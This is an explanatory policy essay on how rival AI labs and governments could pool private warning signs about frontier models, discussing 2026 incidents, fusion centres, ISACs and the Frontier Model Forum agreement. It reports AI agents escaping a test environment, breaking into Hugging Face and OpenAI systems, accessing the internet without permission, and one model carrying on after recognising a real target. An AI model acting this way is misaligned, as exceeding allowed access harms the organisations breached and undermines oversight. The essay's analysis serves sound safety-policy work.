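# Pooling private warning signs about frontier AI among rivals who distrust each other

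## What the warning signs are and why rivals keep them private

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each developer, or lab, tests its own models, monitors its own users and defends its own computers. Governments also test some models, and their intelligence agencies track groups that might misuse them. Evidence that a model is dangerous, or that someone is misusing it, is therefore scattered among organisations that have reasons to distrust one another. Each piece of this evidence is a warning sign, and one alone often proves little. Pooling means combining warning signs from several organisations so that they can draw a conclusion none could draw alone.

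In July 2026 two companies each had part of the information needed to explain a break-in. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had contained the attack and gone to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from a cybersecurity test. Between the two announcements, on July 19, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in a machine beneath their testing environment and used it to move into OpenAI's internal systems, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts. Matching the victim with the developer sooner might or might not have prevented that second break-in,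 but it would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate.

### Five kinds of warning sign

Labs measure what a model can do before they release it, and the results are often ambiguous at first. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capability, a level defined in its own safety framework. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the threshold. This meant that, given suitable tools and access, the model could work without step-by-step human help to discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended systems, and devise attacks that used them. For most of August, OpenAI had an alarming result that it could not yet interpret, and another lab's results on a comparable model might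 have helped.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. OpenAI had at least two before the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test could continue. Axios reports that OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. One company held both signs, so gathering warning signs in one place is not enough to ensure an early response.

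Labs also close the accounts of people they catch using their models for propaganda or hacking, and keep a record of what those people did. OpenAI publishes some of these cases, and the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists one from 2024 about a covert Iranian influence operation. But a banned user can move to a competitor, whose staff may never have seen that pattern of misuse.

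A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, gets a model to do what its protections should prevent. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos 5 and its safeguarded form, Fable 5. According to *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), Anthropic disputed the decision and called the trigger a narrow jailbreak that did not work universally. How much such a bypass matters depends partly on whether it also works on other companies' models, which the company that first learns of it is badly placed to determine.

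The last kind concerns theft or copying of the model itself. Thieves can steal the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. It is also possible to copy a model without its weights through distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers in bulk and training a cheaper model on them. US labs warned the authorities about sophisticated distillation in September 2026. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct attempts may be simple enough to stop, but buying conversations from third parties is much harder to catch.

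Governments also hold some of the warning signs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had signed agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement then disappeared from the department's website. Intelligence agencies also know things about hostile states and weapons programmes that no lab could learn from its own users.

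### What the holders fear

Labs are afraid to share warning signs partly because of what they reveal. A capability result shows how strong an unreleased model is. A near-miss report describes a company's internal network, including its weaknesses. A report on a banned campaign can reveal how the lab detected it, and if the report leaks, the culprits will know what to change. The report may also expose customers' conversations. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants labs to pass threat information to a classified government centre, but even she would exclude identifiable user logs and proprietary information.

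A bypass is also awkward to share because anyone who reads a working description can use it. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange safety and security information, plans to share some material that it considers too sensitive to publish. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* cites "information hazards", meaning harm from the knowledge spreading. Intelligence agencies face a similar problem, because what an agency knows about a weapons programme can reveal how it found out. Many people who work at the labs are also not US citizens and cannot get a security clearance. Hersman thinks it neither realistic nor appropriate to spread such material widely inside the companies.

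Companies may also keep warning signs private because they fear the consequences of sharing them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage and legal liability as the fears that erode sharing fastest. The Forum is an industry body and would be expected to raise these fears, but there were examples in 2026. About five weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had breached Hugging Face, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

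Anthropic's experience in June was harsher. On June 12, the government imposed export controls that immediately barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted until June 30. However the government learned of the bypass, a lawyer at any other lab could conclude that sharing a similar warning sign might lead to restrictions on the lab's own models.

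Sharing can also be illegal in itself. Export control laws restrict passing on information that could help others build weapons, and a lab that transmits a controlled finding risks civil penalties and criminal liability. Competition law is also a concern when the leading firms in an industry pool what they know. Hersman concludes that current law makes it safer to stay silent. This may be the most important obstacle, because goodwill on both sides cannot remove it.

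Fear of bad press is harder to document as a motive, though Google's conduct hints at it. In May its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Irregular notified the relevant labs in late July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the incidents on September 18. By then *The Wall Street Journal* had approached the company. Google's explanation, relayed on Simon Willison's weblog (2026), was that the model had harmed none of the companies and had stopped each time it realised that its target was real. That position is defensible for each incident on its own, but how much a warning sign matters depends on what other people have seen.

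Sharing can also help because one disclosure can prompt another. Two days after OpenAI's announcement of July 21, Anthropic began searching its own records of 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest from April (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Some of this evidence had therefore sat unread for half a year before a rival's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look.

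### What pooling adds, in numbers

Suppose that, before anyone looks at the new evidence, there is a 1% chance (the prior probability) that one group is using several labs' models to plan the same attack. Three labs each notice something odd, and each observation is five times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, is simplest in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Each lab multiplies those odds by 5 and gets 5 to 99, which is 5/104, or about 5%. A sensible safety team might log that and carry on. If the three labs combine their evidence, and it is independent, the factors multiply:

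1/99 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/99

Odds of 125 to 99 are a probability of 125/224, or about 56%. Each lab has learned only what the others already knew, but that is enough to make a remote worry more likely than not. If only two of the three labs had pooled their signs, they would have reached about 20%.

Multiplying the labs' evidence works only if it is independent, meaning that once we fix whether the threat is real, what one lab sees has no bearing on what another sees. If all three labs noticed the same event, perhaps because one contractor sent each of them the same tip, they have three copies of one piece of evidence, and the right answer stays near 5%. Multiplying anyway gives 56%, more than ten times the right answer.

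The incidents of 2026 show how easily related reports could be mistaken for independent ones. Four labs reported that their models had broken into real systems during testing, but some of these incidents appear to share a cause. Irregular told Sabin that the Gemini cases involved the same security issues as similar incidents at other labs. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) likewise traces the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agent had exploited an unknown vulnerability to get online. The reports that trace back to one vendor's faults should count roughly once as evidence that test environments leak. They are closer to separate observations of how models behave when they stumble on a real target, since Anthropic's Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that a system was real, and Gemini stopped. Whether two reports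 are independent therefore depends on the question, and judging it requires knowing where each report came from, which contributors may want to hide.

A search that finds nothing is also evidence. Suppose two labs see the suspicious pattern, but a third searches properly and finds nothing, a result five times as likely if there is no threat. That result multiplies the odds of a threat by 1/5, bringing them back to 5 to 99, or a probability of about 5%. If labs pool only alarms, their estimate of the probability will be too high. Clean results also call for some caution, because Anthropic's first search missed a case.

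The 1% and the factor of five are illustrative. Labs would have to estimate the actual values and would probably disagree about them.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People use "information sharing" loosely for several different activities. In its May 2026 brief the Frontier Model Forum separates them as follows.

| Activity | When it happens | Who tells whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
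| Information sharing | Continuously, before any defined trigger | Companies, researchers and governments tell one another | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets set criteria, within a deadline | Usually a company tells an authority | Oversight |
| Incident response | At once, when someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case; the affected developer leads | Containment and repair |

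Pooling belongs mostly in the first row. A legal duty to report needs a threshold, and a near miss or an odd signal will often fall below it. The Forum argues that voluntary channels work better for these signals, and that companies will hold back if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report. It adds that a reporting mandate does not give anyone the capacity to respond.

The Forum's member companies would have to do the reporting, so their preference for narrow mandates is unsurprising. The distinction is still useful. OpenAI's observations in May and June were information to share, the July breach was an incident, and stopping the agents was a response. A mandate also doesn't cover every incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the model that did most of the work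 in the breach, because OpenAI used it only internally.

### Four tests, and the proposals

Any scheme for pooling has to pass four tests.

1. Do the parties contribute? A pool to which the best-informed lab sends nothing may mislead the rest.
2. Does the secret stay secret, both from rivals and from anyone who might punish the contributor?
3. Is the combined signal sound? Someone has to weed out duplicates, count the clean results and notice when several reports share one cause.
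4. Does anyone act? OpenAI's June alert reached the people on call, and the test went on.

Meeting one test can make another harder to meet. Removing a report's origin protects the contributor but makes double counting harder to spot. Giving the pooled reports to a body with the power to act may scare contributors away.

The proposals differ in whom the holders of warning signs would have to trust. Hersman wants a government "AI Threat Fusion Center", where cleared staff from agencies and labs would combine company data with classified intelligence. The companies can instead run the exchange themselves, as the Frontier Model Forum's members have done under a March 2025 agreement. Rivals do cooperate on some things. In September 2026 OpenAI was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*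 (2026). A third design, borrowed from aviation, sends confidential reports to a neutral body that knows each reporter's identity but removes it before using the report. Cryptographers offer a fourth, secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs, so no one has to be trusted with all the data. The view opposed to all four is that pooling would do more harm than good.

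## A government intelligence centre as the place where signals meet

Labs cannot see what an intelligence agency sees, however well they cooperate. An agency might, for example, intercept a message in which a weapons programme arranges to buy access to a model. Supporters of a government hub begin their argument here, because only the state can provide such intelligence.

Filling it can matter a great deal even when neither side's evidence is strong. In the earlier example, one lab's observation multiplied the odds of a threat by 5, which raised its probability from 1% to about 5%. Suppose an agency holds an intercept that is twenty times as likely if the threat is real. On its own, the intercept takes the agency to odds of 20 to 99, or about 17%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they give

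1/99 × 5 × 20 = 100/99

which is slightly better than even. A second lab's observation would take the probability to 83%. Classified information can also bring an estimate down. If the agency knows that the suspicious account belongs to a contractor who tests defences against pathogens, everyone can stop worrying about it.

The law gives the state further advantages. It can prosecute people who leak its secrets, whereas a company can only sack or sue them, and legislators can shield companies from liability for the information they share. Once a threat looks real, officials can make arrests, impose sanctions or force a model off the market, as they did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. The power to force models off the market also makes labs reluctant to report, so a hub's designers have to decide how closely to connect that power to the staff who receive the reports.

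### Hersman's threat fusion centre

Hersman proposes a fusion centre, a government office that merges intelligence from several agencies, and would include the labs as well. Its staff would pass company data and classified intelligence between members every day and use both to write risk assessments. They would test frontier models under classified conditions and give labs a fixed channel for reporting signs of malicious use. They would also judge whether releasing a scientific dataset with both peaceful and military uses would do harm, and send out warnings in a crisis.

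She would start with biology, because biological misuse is rare and companies and government have no established channel for discussing it. Cyberattacks are common, so defenders know roughly what they look like and already have such channels. Intelligence about biological threats is also often highly classified, so labs have to imagine the threats their safeguards are meant to stop.

The centre would bring together the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, with CIA analysts and people from the labs. Hersman expects only a small core of experts to have clearances, because clearances take a long time. Others would get one-time briefings on a particular secret. Labs could lend staff temporarily, which would help the centre get expertise despite the gap between government and industry pay. Companies and officials would govern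 the centre together. Her model is the National Counterterrorism Center, a federal body that combines intelligence about terrorism and follows written rules on handling information about Americans.

Hersman would limit the centre's powers. It could issue warnings, but another body would have to order any response. It would collect no foreign intelligence itself and do no police work. Firewalls would stop officials from using information that companies had shared for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and safe harbours, which legally protect those who act in good faith, would reduce the companies' liability. She cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a precedent.

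Suppose a lab reports that its unreleased model can help design a pathogen. The officials who hear about it will want to stop the release and will call that protection, but the lab may find it hard to tell from punishment. In June the government used export controls, a security measure, yet Hersman herself describes how officials administered them as seemingly punitive. A firewall that blocked only punishment might therefore not have spared Anthropic, while one that blocked every unwelcome use of a lab's report would leave the centre with nobody to warn. Hersman does not define where the line between protection and punishment falls, and a lab's lawyers would probably want to know before they sent anything.

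To address competition law, she proposes mixing anonymised data inside the centre so that rivals never give it to one another, though someone there would still need to know where each item came from. Export controls are a harder obstacle, and she thinks Congress may have to change the law.

### How a report moves through a fusion centre

Intelligence agencies have long-standing routines for taking a report from arrival to warning, though Hersman's article does not follow a single report through that process. A lab might, for example, notice an account asking questions about stabilising a toxin, in roughly the order a production team would need the answers.

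The lab's liaison officer sends a report over a secure line, noting what staff saw, when they saw it and whether anyone had tipped them off. An analyst logs the report, checks that it falls within the centre's remit and removes customer details irrelevant to the threat. The analyst then moves the lab's name to a restricted file, so most readers will learn only that the report came from "a US developer with direct access".

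The analyst needs that file for the next step, matching. A search turns up an intercept in which a foreign official mentions the reseller that sold the account. Treating this as corroboration would be a mistake if the lab examined the account only because the same agency had dropped a hint about that reseller. Intelligence officers call this mistake circular reporting, in which one piece of information comes back through a second channel and the reader takes it for confirmation.

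The combined report now contains material from two owners and is subject to originator control, the rule that whoever supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. US agencies mark such documents ORCON, and a recipient must ask the originator before passing one on. The rule makes agencies willing to share at all, and a lab might want the same right, for instance to keep its report from competitors or a regulator. But the rule also gives every contributor to a combined report a veto over wider release. If four contributors would each agree to a release 80% of the time, and they decide independently, all four would agree only 41% of the time.

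Analysts usually get round the problem with a tear line. They write the report in two parts, separated by a line where a reader could once tear the page. The upper part contains the secret details. The lower part gives the substance at a lower classification, or none, without revealing the source. In this case the upper part might describe the intercepted call and name the official, the lab and the reseller. The lower part might read: "Accounts bought through resellers and used to ask about stabilising toxins deserve review. Moderate confidence."

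The centre sends the full version to the few cleared people who need it and the part below the tear line to the labs' safety teams. Hersman considers tear lines essential, along with rules that lower a document's classification after a set time. A safety team can act on the part it receives but will struggle to judge its reliability, because the team does not know whether "moderate confidence" rests on one intercept or five. It therefore has little basis for deciding how many paying customers to suspend.

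### What Washington has built so far

By December 2026 the US government had several parts of such a centre, but in different places. In July the White House launched a group that links AI developers with operators of essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. An executive order in June had directed the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Defense Department and the NSA to set it up, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Members tell one another about security flaws that AI systems have found in their software, so that they do not all work on the same ones. The group includes developers of open-source models, though the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, did not name them. Sharing these flaws helps a hospital, for example, repair its software, but it reveals little about whether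 the model that found a flaw is dangerous or who else is using that model.

The Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, is closer to the intelligence agencies. Its name follows President Trump's order that federal agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Its chair, Jay Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, so he is well placed to combine their secrets with the labs' test results. But the Force's published work with the companies has so far instead been about the controls that each company runs on its own models.

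Those controls come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

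In early December the companies agreed on dates for five commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. None of the five commits a company to share information with the other signatories. The closest provision in the accord itself is a promise to meet regularly on standards and best practices, which companies can keep without disclosing any incidents.

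### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

The government had meanwhile become a hub for one kind of warning sign without announcing it. Much of internet encryption relies on RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or on elliptic curves, which allow shorter keys. A large quantum computer would break both, so governments and companies have been moving to "post-quantum" standards that use other mathematics.

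From the summer of 2026, the labs and the administration talked privately about a more immediate danger. At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and the Commerce Department's model-testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

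Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Anthropic found a serious attack on elliptic curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI "largely replicated" it in November. The newspaper could not determine how severe the weakness was, but one of its sources thought the attack appeared to affect only a weaker version of the cryptography.

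The public first heard about a different piece of research. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. It said the results had no practical consequences for systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shown them beforehand to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. On December 2 the government issued two warnings. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive national networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed and describing a significant threat. The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office said jointly that those discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Neither warning named an algorithm that the discoveries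 affected.

The NSA's advice and the joint statement are compatible. An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and read it once a method becomes available, so a secret that must last for twenty years is already at risk from an attack that may arrive in five. The NSA was addressing people who keep such secrets, while the joint statement was for everyone. But readers had to work this out for themselves, and many could not. Reuters could not reconcile the warnings at first, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, CyberScoop's editor, Otto (2026), connected the NSA's advice to Anthropic's lattice papers, which turned out to be unrelated.

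In posts collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on something serious and that people should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on widely used elliptic curves that needed no quantum computer. His guess fits what the *Times* later reported. The privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) gathered these and other accounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Any tear line risks revealing some of what the government is withholding. If Valsorda was right, the NSA's public guidance revealed a good part of it, because advice on what to replace also tells readers where the weakness may be.

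Investors also had to guess. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, fell sharply along with other cryptocurrencies, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly.

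On Saturday, December 5, the companies and the government tried again, this time together. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government, and these were the findings it had referred to on December 2. The weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies now planned to adopt those standards earlier, in the first half of 2027. The White House circulated the statement along with one from Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential. An unnamed US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that nobody needed to hoard food. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300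 to nearly $44,700 that day but had lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

None of these accounts gives the date when either company learned of the other's finding. The companies explicitly withhold their exact discovery timelines in the joint statement. The *Times* dates the discoveries but not any contact between the discoverers, and "largely replicated" seems in tension with "separately found". OpenAI may have reached the same result knowing nothing of Anthropic's, or it may have known that there was something to find, which helps considerably in mathematics.

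Whether the second team had a hint matters because the officials' main worry was that China could put enormous computing power into finding the same weakness. If two teams found it within weeks of each other without a hint, a third well-equipped team could probably find it soon too. A hint would make the second team's success much weaker evidence of this. The advantage of a hub is that the government received both reports, so it is better placed than anyone outside the two companies to know whether there was a hint. However, the public cannot check whether officials drew the right conclusion.

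The government did rather well at receiving reports. Rival companies told it about alarming results, which stayed secret for months. The problem was mostly the announcement. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) calls the disclosure messy and confusing, and points out that neither the companies nor officials had explained whether the findings break any standard or only weaken the assumptions behind it. This silence can be defended, since naming the algorithm would tell an adversary what to attack, but people began guessing within a day or so anyway.

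The episode also weakens the claim that a government hub can order a response. According to the *Times*, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict further cryptographic research to small teams working closely with the agency. One official told the newspaper, as relayed by Slashdot, that the NSA did not believe it could issue binding restrictions. The companies argued in public that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Other arms of the government can compel a lab, as the export controls in June demonstrated, but the agency with the expertise to understand this warning apparently could only make a request.

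Soghoian points out that the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so if it had already known about the weakness, it would have had a reason to keep quiet and use it. Only people with access to classified information can say whether this happened. The government has a procedure for deciding when to reveal security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics behind encryption. As he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they speak out, which leaves few informed people free to criticise.

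These arrangements depart from Hersman's design on the points meant to reassure companies. She would isolate the centre from foreign intelligence collection, but the NSA is a collection agency. She would separate it from punitive regulation, but VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and mostly approves of it. The labs still came forward, which suggests that they will tell a powerful agency about something that frightens them. It is much less clear whether they would report an ambiguous near miss to the same agency, because they would risk little by staying silent.

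### The record of American fusion centres

The United States has run fusion centres for two decades, mostly for policing. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, states and large cities used federal money to set up dozens of them so that local police and federal agencies could combine what they knew about terrorism. Their record is the best available guide to how such offices operate once the emergency that prompted them has passed.

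In October 2012 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a harsh review, *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*. Its investigators reviewed more than a year of draft intelligence reports that Department of Homeland Security officials had filed from the centres. They judged the reports uneven in quality and often late, and most had nothing to do with terrorism. Reviewers at the department's headquarters had cancelled many drafts, some because they contained nothing useful and others because they risked violating the privacy or civil liberties of the people they described. The department could not tell the subcommittee precisely how much it had spent on the centres.

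Defenders replied that the investigators had measured the wrong thing. They argued that the centres are useful mainly for sending federal intelligence to local police and helping with ordinary crime, and that the reports sent to Washington reflect neither. The department called the findings outdated and misleading, and Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the subcommittee's parent committee, rejected the investigators' central conclusion that the centres had contributed little to federal counterterrorism. In 2013 the majority staff of the House Homeland Security Committee published a much more favourable study, which called the network a national asset. But it found that the network was not working as cohesively as it should and called for better measures of its performance, so even supporters could not easily show what the money had achieved.

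A breach in 2020 exposed a different weakness. Many fusion centres and police forces used websites that one small Texas company, Netsential, had built and hosted. A hacker copied their files, and in June a group of transparency activists published them as BlueLeaks, including internal bulletins and personal details of officers and suspects. Originator control did not protect the contributors, because it binds only people who follow the rules. A centre holding several labs' unreleased capability results would attract far more capable thieves than those websites did, although classified networks are also much harder to break into than a contractor's website.

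How far this record applies to an AI centre is debatable. The National Counterterrorism Center, Hersman's model, works mainly with intelligence that federal agencies have already gathered, whereas her contributors would be a handful of labs with specialist staff. But both would face the difficulty of looking for something very rare. Suppose that labs send in 1,000 suspicious accounts, of which one belongs to a real plot, and that analysts flag real plots 90% of the time and harmless accounts only 5% of the time. They will flag about 50 harmless accounts, and the chance that any given flagged account is the real one is below 2%. Even with this respectable analysis, the centre would look nearly always wrong to outsiders. Hersman wants labs and officials to rehearse together before a crisis to find flaws in the design. Rehearsals could test the secure lines and legal agreements, but they would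 test this problem poorly, because participants in an exercise know that there is a plot to find.

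## A sharing body run by the companies themselves

The argument for a sharing body run by the companies is that a lab risks less by telling its rivals about a dangerous bypass than by telling the government. If it tells the government, it may lose the use of its model for a while, as Anthropic did in June. If it tells other labs, it may lose some business, but they cannot fine it, prosecute it or force its product off the market. Other labs also have a reason to listen, because they will probably meet the same problem within months, and their engineers need no security clearance to hear about it.

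Suppose a lab discovers a way of phrasing requests that gets past its safeguards on dangerous biology. Its staff send the method to one named person at each of five other companies, who all try it that afternoon. If it works on most of the other models, the weakness probably lies in something the labs have in common, such as a training method, and they can look for a fix together. If it works on none of them, the first lab knows the fault is its own. A common agreement also saves a lot of negotiation, because six companies would need 15 confidentiality agreements if each pair negotiated its own.

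The protection from punishment is limited because each rival that receives a report keeps a copy, which a court or an attorney general can demand. A lab that sends a damaging record to five competitors creates five more places where investigators could find it, so even a private sharing body needs some legal protection.

### How an ISAC works

American industries already have membership bodies of this kind, called information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which firms in one industry exchange information about security threats. In May 1998 President Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting critical infrastructure, encouraged companies to create an ISAC and left the design to them. Financial firms formed the first in 1999, and more than two dozen sectors now have one.

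Members usually pay a fee that rises with their size, so a small bank can join cheaply while the largest banks carry most of the cost. The higher tiers include extras such as more user accounts. A member that notices an attack submits the technical details, such as the internet address it came from. The member can put its name on the report or ask the centre to leave it off. If the name is left off, the centre's staff confirm that a real member sent the report, remove anything that would identify the sender and circulate the rest.

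Each message carries a label that tells recipients how far they may pass it on. Most ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol. A British government agency devised it in the early 2000s, and an international association of incident response teams now maintains it. The right-hand column below shows how a lab might use the labels.

| Label | Who may see the message | What a lab might send under it |
|---|---|---|
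| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | A working bypass that nobody has repaired |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Test questions for a dangerous capability |
| Amber | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Signs that thieves are targeting a cloud service |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public | The way a banned group disguises its accounts |
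| Clear | Anyone | General advice |

The labels have no legal force, and an ISAC can do little more than expel a member that ignores one. The system works mainly because members expect to need one another again.

Supporters of ISACs often point to the attacks of 2012 and 2013, when hackers flooded the websites of dozens of American banks with traffic. The banks exchanged details of the traffic through their ISAC, so those hit later could prepare filters. Conditions for sharing were close to ideal because the attacks were already public, every bank was a potential victim, and admitting to an attack revealed nothing about a bank's products.

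### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The closest thing the labs have to an ISAC is the agreement that all six of the Forum's members signed in March 2025. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year settling what the companies could exchange and what legal protection they needed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information:

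- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission, including who the attackers might be and how they operate
- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mounting cyberattacks or acting autonomously

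These categories fit some warning signs better than others. An attempt to steal a model's weights belongs in the second, and an ambiguous capability result belongs in the third. A propaganda campaign run through ordinary paid accounts is harder to place, because the people behind it are using the model as customers rather than attacking it. A near miss inside a lab's own test environment might count as evidence of autonomy, but none of the categories explicitly covers it.

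The agreement also limits how members may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, monitoring members' own systems, looking for security gaps in those systems, strengthening safeguards, planning for incidents, designing safety tests, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies and developing models more safely. The last includes generating artificial training data to close a known safety gap. The list is meant to reassure a lab that rivals will not use its disclosures to build better products.

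Such a rule is hard to enforce. An engineer who learns how a competitor's model became good at finding software flaws cannot forget it when she returns to her own work. Anyone trying to build a capability can also use a good test for it as a target. None of the nine uses mentions passing a warning to a government, although the Forum says it is exploring how to share with government partners.

The Forum keeps the scope narrow on purpose. It argues that under a vague mandate, companies send one another large amounts of material without context, while the important items reach no one because nobody has the job of receiving them. It prefers to connect the teams that work on a particular risk. It has also built what it calls legal and technical infrastructure to keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

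The Frontier Model Forum describes its results positively but vaguely. In February 2026 it reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. By May it credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Its executive director gave Congress a similar account on June 4 in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). He described the arrangement as a "side agreement" to which every member is a party, and put the Forum's spending on security research and evaluations at more than $10 million.

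Outsiders cannot check much of this. None of these accounts includes the number of items shared, the names of the companies that contributed, or a case in which one lab's warning led another to prevent harm. In the only specific examples, which predate the agreement, the Forum briefed researchers at other companies on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about misuse. Those briefings may well have been useful, but they covered material the companies had chosen to make public, so they provide little evidence of whether a lab will tell its rivals something it would prefer to keep secret.

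The events of summer 2026 were a better test, and the public record is not encouraging. OpenAI had warning signs in May and June, but Anthropic searched its own records only after the public announcement in July, when the agreement was 16 months old. OpenAI may have said something through the Forum earlier, but the timing doesn't suggest it did. Axios reported that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes its models for dangerous abilities, had already asked for better sharing in December 2025, when he told lawmakers that companies needed ways to share proactively with one another as well as "good and quick and sensitive channels" for novel threats.

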